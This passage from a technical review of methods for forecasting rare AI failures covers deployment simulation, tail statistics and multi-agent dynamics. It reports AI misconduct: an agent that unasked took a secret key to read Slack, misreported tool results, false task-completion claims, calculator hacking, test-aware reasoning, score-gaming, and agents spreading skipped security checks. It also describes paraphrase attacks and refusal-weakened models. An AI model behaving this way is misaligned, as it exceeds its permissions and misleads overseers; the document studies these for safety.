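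Failure rates change even without a new model. The typical failure's rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, though OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during that time. The researchers had sampled conversations from long periods to get a broad mix, but now think the most recent ones may give better forecasts.

The fifth step also requires the developer to keep measuring the same way. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since publishing them. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) forecast about 56 harassing replies per 100,000, while the next card forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a direct comparison of the two models in the newer simulation found no significant difference in harassment, so most of the apparent drop probably came from changes in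 measurement. OpenAI therefore now compares one simulation with another when it forecasts whether a failure will become more common.

### Extending the method to agents

Agents are harder to simulate because one reply can involve hundreds of actions that depend on files, servers and websites. Giving an unreleased model access to real systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model make up the response to each tool call. If the agent called a tool to list files, for example, the second model wrote a plausible list.

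They tested this on about 120,000 runs of Codex by OpenAI's own employees. The simulating model could look up what had happened in the original run, execute commands in a copy of the code from that time, search a database of past tool responses, and read from some network services without changing them. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, saw the beginning of a run followed by two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the model had all of them, close to the 50% expected if the judge couldn't tell the endings apart.

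This measures how realistic the simulation looks to one judge, not how well it forecasts harm. The 49.5% is also an average, so a simulation that was perfect in 99% of runs and recognised every time in the other 1% would get the same score. That 1% might be the runs in which an agent did something the original had not done, such as asking for help on a public forum. The researchers note that the record of the original run is less useful when the new model takes a very different path. Harmful runs may often take such a path.

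When GPT-5.4 replayed its own runs, its rates of misbehaviour were roughly within the margin of error of the real rates. This is some evidence that the simulation is accurate for failures common enough to count, but it doesn't test a forecast for a new model. Williams and colleagues published forecasts for GPT-5.5's internal use but didn't compare them with its real runs. The test also didn't cover customers, whose tools, permissions and tasks may differ from those of OpenAI's staff.

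OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applied the method to 54,218 internal Codex tasks. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 runs by GPT-6 Astra for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Misbehaviour counts as serious if a reasonable user would not expect it and would strongly object to it. In one case, an agent investigating duplicate notifications, without asking, took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

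The drop is 53%, but with so few cases the true reduction could be from about 30% to 70%. The judge picked the simulated ending only 42.6% of the time, so this simulation was easier to recognise than the earlier one. Astra's written reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76% of the original runs, which came from several models. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. OpenAI treats the result as a signal about risk inside the company, not a direct measure of safety for customers.

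### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether they could use WildChat instead, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish the text. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer models write the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the failure rates with those in real use.

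The forecasts were less accurate but still informative. About 95% were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, and the correlation was 0.65. In Williams and colleagues' own comparison of three models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. With WildChat, GPT-5.1 even showed calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, although none of the original conversations could have contained it.

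The six kinds of failure most closely connected with agents, such as misreporting tool results or claiming to have finished a task, had forecast errors about 37 times as large as the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. These larger errors are the clearest evidence that forecasts get worse when the sampled conversations don't resemble the work the model will do.

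Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from several companies by how often a judge found any misbehaviour. For 11 models, they compared this ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to draw out serious misbehaviour. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which of two explanations is right. A model's everyday failures may indicate how it will behave when the stakes are high. Alternatively, common, minor failures may dominate Petri's overall scores too, in which case the agreement is little evidence about rare, serious ones.

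### The limit for rare failures

A simulation can only count failures that appear in its sample. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in a sample of one million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%.

So the developer would miss the failure about nine times in ten, even though a fleet with 100 million conversations a month would have about ten cases every month. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

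Finding no cases still rules out high rates. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one for which the chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After a million conversations without a failure, the rate could still be 3 in a million, or 300 failures a month across the fleet's 100 million conversations. To bring the upper limit down to 1 in 10 million, the developer would need 30 million conversations without a failure.

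The rule assumes that the grader detects every failure. If the grader detects only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. Correlation between runs also raises the limit. In the earlier example, a million runs in correlated groups of 100 gave only as much information as about 168,000 independent runs, which would raise the limit from 3 to about 18 in a million. The limit also applies only to the kind of work in the sample, so a million conversations about recipes without a failure can't be used to estimate the risk from an agent that can change a bank's payment software.

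The limit is even higher for failures that nobody has described yet. For GPT-5.4, the researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They concluded that any new kind must be rarer than about 1 in 35,000. This assumes that there were at most ten new kinds and that the audit would notice any that appeared at least ten times. The only support for the second assumption is that the audit, applied in hindsight, would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. Calculator hacking was an easy case because it was the most common misbehaviour in the study.

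Williams and colleagues suggest the stratified sampling described earlier. A developer that doesn't know which conversations are risky has to extrapolate from the failures it can observe to rarer ones.

### Which of the four predictions the method serves

Deployment simulation mainly predicts how often known kinds of failure will occur, if they are common enough to appear in the sample. It is most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, as with misreported tool results. Developers should still compare the forecast with the old model's rates, because a large difference may reflect a real change or, as with calculator hacking, a fault in the simulation.

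The same data can help show the circumstances in which failures arise. In its simulation of GPT-5.5's internal use, OpenAI sorted the flagged runs by what the user had asked for and what the agent did wrong. After human review, the resulting patterns covered 86.4% of the flags. The patterns that had become more common included treating existing work as the agent's own and taking action when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of these failures were minor, so they are weak evidence about the circumstances of serious harm.

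The method gives little information about how bad the worst failure will be. OpenAI's severity scale has a top level for actions that form part of a broader harmful plan, and no run in the simulations of GPT-5.5 or Astra reached it. Even if the monitor would have recognised every such action, finding none in 54,218 Astra tasks is still compatible, by the rule of three, with a rate of up to about 1 in 18,000.

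The method also cannot identify which future run will cause harm. Every conversation in the simulation has already taken place with another model, and the new model's reply never reaches the user.

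## Forecasting the worst cases from the tail

Counting failures treats all passed tests alike, though some may have come close to failing. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000, a developer who asks once will almost certainly record a pass, just as if the model always refused. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, use such differences in risk to forecast failures that have not yet happened.

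### From pass or fail to a probability

A query is a single input to a model, and its elicitation probability is the chance that a sampled reply shows a given behaviour. A developer can estimate this probability by sampling many replies. If the behaviour is writing one particular sentence, the developer can instead calculate the probability that the model assigns to that sentence, which takes far less compute.

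Models often seem to have a small but non-zero probability of complying with a harmful request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had complied at least once with 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of this rise may come from errors by the AI judge that graded the replies. If every reply were safe, a judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 would still flag at least one reply for 63% of the requests.

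Jones and colleagues define three kinds of risk for n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ.

- The worst-query risk is the largest of these probabilities.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5.
- The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one query draws the behaviour if the model answers each query once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

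These measures can differ greatly. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the worst-query risk is also 1 in 100,000 and no query crosses the threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63%. "Worst" here means most likely to go wrong, not most damaging, so a query that always draws a mild insult produces the highest possible worst-query risk.

### The straight line through the highest scores

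To forecast the largest probability among queries it has not tested, the developer first converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

s = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and has no upper limit, so a forecast made in scores always converts back to a probability below 1.

Let S(s) be the share of queries that score above s. Jones and colleagues assume that among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share follows a straight line:

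log S(s) ≈ a·s + b,

where a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. Now let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so −log n = a·Q(n) + b, and therefore

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a.

Jones and colleagues print this formula with the opposite sign on b, apparently by mistake. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and extend it to larger n. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after the Gumbel distribution, which often describes the largest value in a big sample.

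Suppose the top 1 in 100 queries have an elicitation probability of at least 0.001, and the top 1 in 1,000 have at least 0.01. The scores at these two points are −1.93 and −1.53, which gives a = −5.68 and b = −15.58. For n = 10,000, log n is 9.21, so Q(n) is −1.12 and p is 0.046. Because the line is straight, every tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same factor, here two thirds, so p can also be found without calculating a and b.

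| One query in | −log p | Elicitation probability p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.046 |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.36 | 0.26 |

If a developer tested 1,000 queries and none triggered the behaviour with a probability much above 0.01, the developer would thus expect a deployment of a million queries to include one that triggers it with a probability of about 0.25.

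Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in samples, provides the reason to expect a straight line. For a wide range of distributions, the distribution of a large sample's maximum approaches one of three shapes, including the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues favour the Gumbel partly by analogy with training, in which a model's errors shrink predictably as computing power grows. They expected similar regularity because searching more queries for the highest probability is also a kind of optimisation. But the theory doesn't guarantee that the line is already straight among the ten highest scores of a small sample. For example, the maximum of a sample from a bell curve approaches the Gumbel shape as the sample grows, but the bell curve's tail is curved.

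### The 2025 tests

The main test used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries per substance. Jones and colleagues then measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them were to produce a specific harmful sentence in response. From evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how likely that sentence would be for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

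The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Even if every forecast in the 72% had been off by the full factor of ten, the other 28% would have to be off by a factor of about 3,000 on average. Most of these errors were in forecasts of tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

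For comparison, the researchers fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the evaluation set, which assumes that −log p follows a log-normal distribution. Its forecasts were off by a factor of about 250 on average. It underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, against 34% for the Gumbel-tail method. A developer will usually prefer a forecast that is too high, but about one in three Gumbel-tail forecasts was still falsely reassuring.

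A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to real misuse. The researchers sampled whole replies and checked whether a key piece of harmful information appeared anywhere in them. In 75% of the cases where no evaluation query reached an elicitation probability of 0.5 but some later query did, the method predicted that one would.

Another test resembled many deployments. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, for fields such as sales, business and medicine. Under each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Where no prompt in the evaluation set made the bad answer more likely than not, the forecast for the worst prompt was off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, a modest improvement on the log-normal method's 1.9 or so. A model's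 multiple-choice answers may also predict poorly what it does with real tools.

These models are now several generations old, and 90,000 queries is a small deployment. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but they could not test this.

### A later test on prompts from real users

The best independent test so far is less encouraging. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to WildChat prompts marked as toxic, using eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The behaviour they forecast was starting a reply with an offensive word. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

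This was a harsh test because each forecast used only 44 prompts, fewer than half as many as the smallest evaluation set in the 2025 study. Larger samples did not make the forecasts reliable. For one small model, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the worst case among ten times as many prompts as they had sampled. The forecast was too low on average with a sample of 1,000 prompts, close with 5,000, and too high with 25,000, so a developer can't correct it by adding a fixed safety margin.

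The forecast can be too high or too low for several reasons. Even when the tail is straight, fitting a line to ten scores tends to give a forecast that is too high. For a deployment 100 times the size of the evaluation set, the average forecast equals the expected worst case of a deployment 4.6 times that size. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. The forecast is too low if the highest scores grow faster than the line, and too high if they level off.

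Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its highest scores lie closer to a straight line, instead of changing the forecasting method. On the toxic prompts, a gentle version of this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2, and the model still answered ordinary questions normally. Their first attempts on these prompts had left models producing mostly asterisks. They warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by putting the harmful content later in its reply, where the score doesn't detect it.

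### Estimating small probabilities cheaply

The forecast can only be as accurate as the elicitation probabilities it uses, and measuring these by repeated sampling takes many samples. If a query gets a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries, 500 samples have only about a 5% chance of including one.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes an early approach to estimating how often randomly chosen inputs would make a model produce one particular token, a word or part of a word. One family of methods searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects the estimate for having searched. Another fits a simple distribution to the model's internal activity and calculates the probability from that, which can work even when nobody can find such an input.

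Angell and colleagues instead estimate how often a fixed query draws harm. They make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity to weaken its tendency to refuse, then sample replies from that version. Each harmful reply x counts in proportion to how much less likely the original model was to write it:

estimated p = (1/k) × the sum of p_original(x) / p_unsafe(x) over the harmful replies among k samples.

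Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful replies 10% of the time, and each is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. Out of 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 50 are harmful, and each counts as 1/1,000 of a reply. The original model's estimated rate of harmful replies is therefore 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. In tests, this method, known as importance sampling, matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

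*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) develops other ways to sample and study rare outputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using precise estimates of this kind as inputs to the forecast by Jones and colleagues.

Because each estimate took little compute, Angell and colleagues could measure how much a request's wording affects the chance of a harmful reply. They had xAI's model Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, giving 7,725 queries. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the chance of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the most effective paraphrase. Testing one wording therefore shows little about the risk of the request in general.

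They then split the 7,725 queries at random, using 30% to predict the other 70%. If F(t) is the share of evaluation queries with an elicitation probability of at most t, the predicted chance that the worst of n new queries exceeds t is

1 − F(t)ⁿ.

The predictions were close to the actual results, but the task was easier than the one Jones and colleagues attempted because it involved no extrapolation. If no evaluation query exceeds t, then F(t) = 1 and the predicted risk is zero however large n becomes. The random split also put paraphrases of almost every request on both sides. The chance that all 25 versions of a given request fell in the larger part is about 1 in 7,500, so the test almost never required a prediction about an unfamiliar request.

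### When deployment differs from the evaluation

Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that users don't adapt to the model, but attackers do adapt. Angell and colleagues sampled 100 replies from Llama-3.1-8B to each request in a subset of 100. At least one reply was harmful for 11% of the requests in their original wording, and for 61% with the worst of the 25 paraphrases. They chose that paraphrase using estimates that an attacker on a closed model would not have, but someone who keeps rewording a request until it works is also selecting from the tail.

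Evaluation queries that resemble real ones on average are not enough to forecast the worst cases. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still have very different worst cases, because moving a few queries in a million hardly affects the measures. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during deployment, which would reduce the problem because the evaluation queries would come from current use.

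Even a random sample can miss a separate group of dangerous queries. Suppose 99,999 in 100,000 queries are ordinary. Among the ordinary queries, the top 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the top 1 in 1,000 have 1 in 100,000. Extending the line gives a worst-query risk of about 0.0013 for a million queries. But the remaining 1 in 100,000 queries trigger an unrelated fault and cause harm 90% of the time.

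If a share ε of queries belongs to the dangerous group, the chance that an evaluation set of m queries contains none of them while a deployment of N queries contains at least one is

(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N].

For m = 1,000 and N = 1,000,000, this is 99%, so the developer will almost certainly forecast a worst-query risk of 0.0013. The true risk is 0.9, about 700 times higher. The deployment will contain about ten of the dangerous queries, and about nine of them will cause harm.

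A better curve would not help, because the evaluation set would look the same if the dangerous group did not exist. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 300,000 queries for a 95% chance of including at least one from that group. Similarly, 100 of the million deployments in Fleet B are dangerous, and a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them 90% of the time.

Ordinary scores therefore contain information about the worst cases when those cases are extreme versions of a problem that also affects ordinary queries, such as a slightly weak tendency to refuse. They may contain none about cases with a separate cause, such as the misconfigured exercises behind Anthropic's seven harmful runs. A developer that learns of such a cause from a complaint or an incident report can test the affected group of queries directly. In the example, ten queries from the dangerous group would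 be enough to reveal the problem.

### Forecasting damage instead of probability

To forecast how bad the worst case will be, the developer needs a score that measures severity, such as the amount of money an agent that handles payments loses in a run. The shape of the tail then matters even more. Suppose the top 1 in 100 runs lose at least $100 and the top 1 in 1,000 lose at least $1,000. These two figures fit a curve where each tenfold increase in runs adds the same amount to the worst loss, and equally one where it multiplies the loss by the same factor. For 100,000 runs, the first curve predicts a worst loss of around $2,800 and the second around $100,000.

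One alternative is to produce severe cases deliberately and keep track of how rare they are. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does this for replies that waste computing power by running far too long. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the longest replies, generates variations on them and repeats. If each of three rounds keeps the top tenth, and 40% of the resulting prompts produce replies over the target length, the probability that a random prompt does so is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 1 in 2,500.

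The method worked with as few as 200 evaluations and needs only a model's replies, so the researchers could apply it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because the prompts are artificial strings of tokens, researchers can use the probabilities to compare models under identical conditions, but not to estimate how often users would see such replies.

Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the severity of whole runs, but in a very simple world. Their agent crosses a grid towards a goal while avoiding traps, and its score is the expected shortfall from the best possible result. About 0.15% of the layouts contain many traps. An evaluation set of 96 layouts usually includes none of these, while a deployment of 1,920 almost always includes at least one. Their training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 and reduced the worst shortfall by more than two thirds. However, the training had access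 to layouts with many traps, so the experiment doesn't show how to forecast a danger that nobody has sampled.

### From one query to a long run

For an agent, the elicitation probability of harm is the probability that a run from a given starting point causes harm. Measuring it means repeating the run many times from that point. Checking 1,000 starting situations 1,000 times each takes a million runs. At ten minutes per run, that is about 19 years of agent time, though many could run in parallel. Calculating the probability of one harmful sentence can't replace these runs, because an agent can cause the same harm through many different sequences of actions, and the outcome also depends on how other systems respond.

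Importance sampling becomes harder too. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend it to several turns by multiplying the probability ratios, but they have not tested this. Small differences compound over a long run. If the unsafe version makes each of the bank agent's 400 actions 2% more likely than the original does, the run's weight is 1/1.02⁴⁰⁰, or about 1 in 2,800. Runs whose ratios differ slightly at each action can therefore have very different weights, and a handful of runs may determine the estimate. A deliberately unsafe agent also has to run in a sealed environment, so the results depend on how realistic that environment is.

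The danger may also be hard to see from the start of a run. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding an exposed password and an 80% chance of misusing it if it does. The probability of harm is 0.0008 at the start of the run, but 0.8 once the agent has found the password. Even 1,000 repeats from the start would have a 45% chance of showing no harm. Resampling from points within recorded runs can find such moments with much less compute.

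Scores from the same run are closely related. If the developer scores all 400 steps of every run, the ten highest scores may all come from one run, and the fitted line would then describe that run instead of the fleet. Keeping only the highest score from each run solves this problem. The forecast still treats the runs as independent, which is wrong if one agent's mistake is passed to another agent as instructions.

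## What changes when agents influence one another

Suppose a company runs 1,000 coding agents that read one another's notes. One agent writes that it is fine to skip a slow security check, and some agents that read the note start skipping it too. Each agent's probability of causing harm depends on what the others have done, so the company can no longer estimate the total risk by testing agents one at a time and adding up the results.

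Let x be the share of agents that skip the check. Each day, every agent reads the notes of one other agent, picked at random. If that agent skips the check, the reader has a 30% chance of starting to skip it. An agent that already skips it has a 10% chance of going back to running it. The next day's share is then about

x + 0.3 × x × (1 − x) − 0.1 × x.

This is a mean-field model, which replaces each agent's actual partners with the average state of the population. Every agent therefore has the same chance, x, of reading a bad note. If the share of agents skipping the check starts at 10%, it rises to 11.7% the next day and eventually settles at two thirds, where as many agents start skipping the check each day as stop. The developer can forecast all later shares from today's share alone.

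### When a summary can predict its own future

The forecast works because the summary x contains everything about the present that affects tomorrow's x. A detailed state records what every agent is doing, and many detailed states share the same summary. The current summary is enough to predict the next one if all detailed states with the same summary have the same chances of moving to each possible next summary. Mathematicians call this condition lumpability.

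*From Microscopic Heterogeneity to Macroscopic Complexity in the Contrarian Voter Model* (Banisch, 2015) gives a small example of how a summary fails. Each of N agents holds one of two opinions, black or white. At each step, the model picks a random agent and one of its contacts. The agent usually copies the contact's opinion, but with a small probability c it adopts the opposite one. The summary is k, the number of white agents.

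If every agent is equally likely to meet every other, the chance that k rises by one in the next step is

[(N − k) / N] × [(1 − c) × k / (N − 1) + c × (N − k − 1) / (N − 1)].

The first bracket is the chance of picking a black agent. The second is the chance that it meets a white agent and copies it, or meets a black one and does the opposite. With 100 agents, 50 of them white, and c = 0.01, the result is about 25%, no matter which 50 are white.

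The agents could instead form two communities of 50 that almost never meet. If each community is evenly split, the chance that k rises from 50 to 51 is still about 25%. But k is also 50 when one community is entirely white and the other entirely black. Nearly every agent then meets only agents who share its opinion, so an opinion changes only when an agent acts as a contrarian, and the chance that k rises is 0.5%. The summary, k = 50, is the same in both cases, but k is about fifty times more likely to rise in the first.

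Past values of the summary now help predict its future. If both communities are evenly split, the chance that k stays at 50 for ten steps in a row is less than 0.1%, but if each is unanimous and they disagree, it is about 90%. An observer who sees k stay at 50 can therefore guess that it will remain there. Banisch measured this memory effect and found it largest when the communities rarely met and c was neither very small nor very large.

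Counting the white agents in each community separately fixes the problem in this case. That gives 51 × 51 = 2,601 possible summaries, far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰ detailed states, and they can be used to predict future summaries exactly. But counting this way requires knowing who meets whom.

The same problem arises if the coding agents work in ten teams of 100 and read only their own team's notes. If the 10% of agents that skip the check are spread evenly across the teams, the share rises to 11.7% the next day, as before. If they are all in one team, they have no one left to influence, and the share falls to 9%. A developer who sees only the 10% on a dashboard can't tell whether the habit is spreading or dying out.

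### Why large groups can be easier to predict

Mean-field models work best when the agents are identical and meet at random. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) tests this case with a naming game. Two randomly chosen agents each propose one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. Nothing rewards agreement across the whole population, but in most cases the population agrees on one word.

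The researchers used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B. For every possible memory, they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word, and then simulated populations from these probabilities. This let them study groups of thousands without querying a model at every step. The simulations closely matched direct runs of the models.

For most of the eleven word pairs, the same word won more often as the group grew, until it won every time. In one GPT-4o example, that word won 62.6%, 72.0%, 98.1% and 100% of the time as group size increased. The group size at which one word always won ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

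The mean-field equation explains why. Let x_k be the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and let P_k(i, j) be the chance that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting one in state j. Then

rate of change of x_k = −x_k + the sum over all i and j of x_i × x_j × P_k(i, j).

Every population starts with empty memories, so the equation leads to the same result each time for a very large population, where luck averages out. It also accounts for the exceptions, the large Llama populations that failed to agree on "less" or "more". According to the equation, unanimity on either word is unstable for them because a few dissenters would pull the population away from it.

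The summary in this equation is much more detailed than an average. With five remembered encounters, an agent has 1,365 possible memories, and the model tracks the share of agents with each one. A count of how many agents used each word in the last round would not be enough to predict the next, because agents that chose the same word can have different memories and respond differently next time.

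Tests of single agents poorly predicted which word a population would settle on. For the pair "her" and "his", the four models had nearly identical preferences at the start, but Phi-4 and QwQ-32B populations settled on "her" and the other two on "his". In another case, single Llama agents preferred one word, while groups of six or more favoured the other. To predict how 800 interacting agents will behave, a developer may therefore have to test a large group.

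*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) found a similar effect of size when GPT-4o agents chose between the labels "Dog" and "Cat". The winning label varied between trials with eight agents but was consistently "Cat" with 800. Tanaka attributes the difference to sampling noise. An agent's arbitrary early choice becomes evidence for the next agent, so a few chance choices can decide the outcome in a small group, while a weak shared preference wins in a large one.

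An insurer can predict total losses more easily with many customers because independent accidents average out, but agents that interact can all end up doing the same thing. If they settled on skipping a security check, the behavior of a large population would be predictable, but nearly every agent in it would be unsafe.

### Predicting how far a post spreads

Some agents on a social network have far more contacts than others. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) studied how posts spread among 1,000 agents built on mistral:7b, a small open model. Each agent saw a post and how many of its contacts had shared it, then decided whether to share it too. The study used four posts on contested political topics and three kinds of network. Two were random networks, one averaging two contacts per agent and the other five. In the third, most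 agents had three to five contacts, while a few hubs had many more, up to 155.

The researchers first measured how a single agent responds. For an agent with n contacts, m of which have shared the post, they asked the model 200 times and recorded f(m, n), the share of yes answers. This took about two million queries per post. An agent decides again each time another contact shares, so the chance that it has shared by the time m contacts have done so is

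F(m, n) = 1 − [1 − f(1, n)] × [1 − f(2, n)] × … × [1 − f(m, n)].

For example, if the agent has a 20% chance of sharing after the first contact and a 50% chance after the second, F is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%.

A mean-field model then used F to predict how far each post would spread from a given share of initial sharers. The model accounts for how many contacts an agent has but averages over who they are. Its predictions, including whether a post would reach most of the network and how many initial sharers that would take, closely matched full simulations in which the language model made every decision. One post spread slightly earlier than predicted, and another did too, but by less.

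This agreement is unsurprising, and Baumann and Starnini say they expected it. Their agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, so F described them completely. The study is more informative about what happens when a summary omits one of those numbers.

An agent with 2 of its 10 contacts sharing a post shared it at most 1% of the time. An agent with 20 of its 100 contacts sharing did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. A model that uses only the fraction of contacts sharing treats these two agents alike, because the fraction is 20% in both cases. When the researchers averaged the responses by fraction, the predicted share of agents reached was off by an average of 17 to 38 percentage points on the network with hubs. Part of this error arose because the average gave each number of contacts equal weight, so agents with ten or more contacts had 94% of the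 weight but made up 11% of the network. Other weightings still left an error of about 3 points or more in every case.

The error arose because some agents had more contacts than others. In networks with an average of seven contacts, it was zero when every agent had seven, and rose to between 17 and 30 points as the numbers became more unequal. No fixed correction would remove the error, because its direction depended on the post. The averaged model usually predicted too much spread, but for a post about gun rights on the sparsest network, it predicted too little. There, it missed a jump to 73% of agents sharing the post when 1.6% were initial sharers.

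Small errors matter most near such a jump. Suppose each additional sharer leads, on average, to g more. One extra sharer then adds

1 + g + g² + … = 1 / (1 − g)

sharers in total. This is 2 when g is 0.5, 10 when g is 0.9 and 100 when g is 0.99. A developer that slightly misjudges how agents respond to one another can therefore get a good forecast far from the tipping point and a useless one close to it.

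The study covers one model, one prompt and four posts. Agents in real use also remember earlier events and see who is speaking and what they say, and each of these adds something the developer would have to measure.

### What the mathematics guarantees about a varied population

Flint and colleagues' agents were identical, but deployed agents differ from one another. In *Steady-State Approximation Error of Heterogeneous Mean-Field Models*, Ying (2026) proves that a mean-field model can still predict the long-run share of agents in each state when every agent has its own parameters. With M agents, the average squared error is at most of order 1/M. The typical error is therefore at most of order 1/√M, a bound that becomes about ten times smaller with a hundred times as many agents.

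The guarantee concerns the population's shares. In Ying's example, an infection spreads among agents whose susceptibility θ varies evenly between 0 and 1. Infected agents recover after one unit of time on average, and contact others at random at the same rate. Infections also arrive from outside at a rate α. If x is the infected share of the population, the long-run chance that an agent with susceptibility θ is infected is

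(α + θx) / (1 + α + θx).

For α = 0.1, averaging this chance over all agents gives x ≈ 14.7%, but the chance ranges from 9% for the least susceptible agents to 20% for the most susceptible. We can calculate an agent's chance of infection from θ, but not from x alone. Even with θ, we can't tell whether that agent will be infected at a given moment.

An accurate estimate for each agent doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate for the population either, because the agents' outcomes may be correlated. In Ying's extreme example, all the agents are infected or none are, so the infected share is always 0% or 100%, even if each agent has a 15% chance of being infected.

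*Second-Order Steady-State Approximation of Heterogeneous Mean-Field Models* (Ying, 2026) adds formulas for the size of the fluctuations and a correction that makes the forecast more accurate in finite populations. These results also apply to weighted shares, so they can describe a large group, such as all agents with high susceptibility, but not the probabilities of individual agents.

They also don't help with a very small group. In a fleet of a million deployments, an error of order 1/√M is about 0.1%, or 1,000 deployments. Fleet B has only 100 dangerous deployments, so an estimate with that error could miss all of them.

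Unlike the proof for identical agents, this proof also requires that a change in one agent's state shift the course of the whole population by no more than about 1/M. This assumption is reasonable for an agent that talks to a few others, but not for one whose instructions reach hundreds.

### Stable averages on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like social platform for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is the largest public example of agents interacting outside a laboratory. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) converted each post into an embedding and averaged the embeddings by day. Within days, the similarity between daily averages was close to the maximum of 1. But individual posts remained dissimilar and did not form tighter clusters over time.

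Averaging alone could produce this pattern. If two typical posts have a similarity of s, and two days each have N posts drawn from the same mix, the similarity between the daily averages is about

s / [s + (1 − s) / N].

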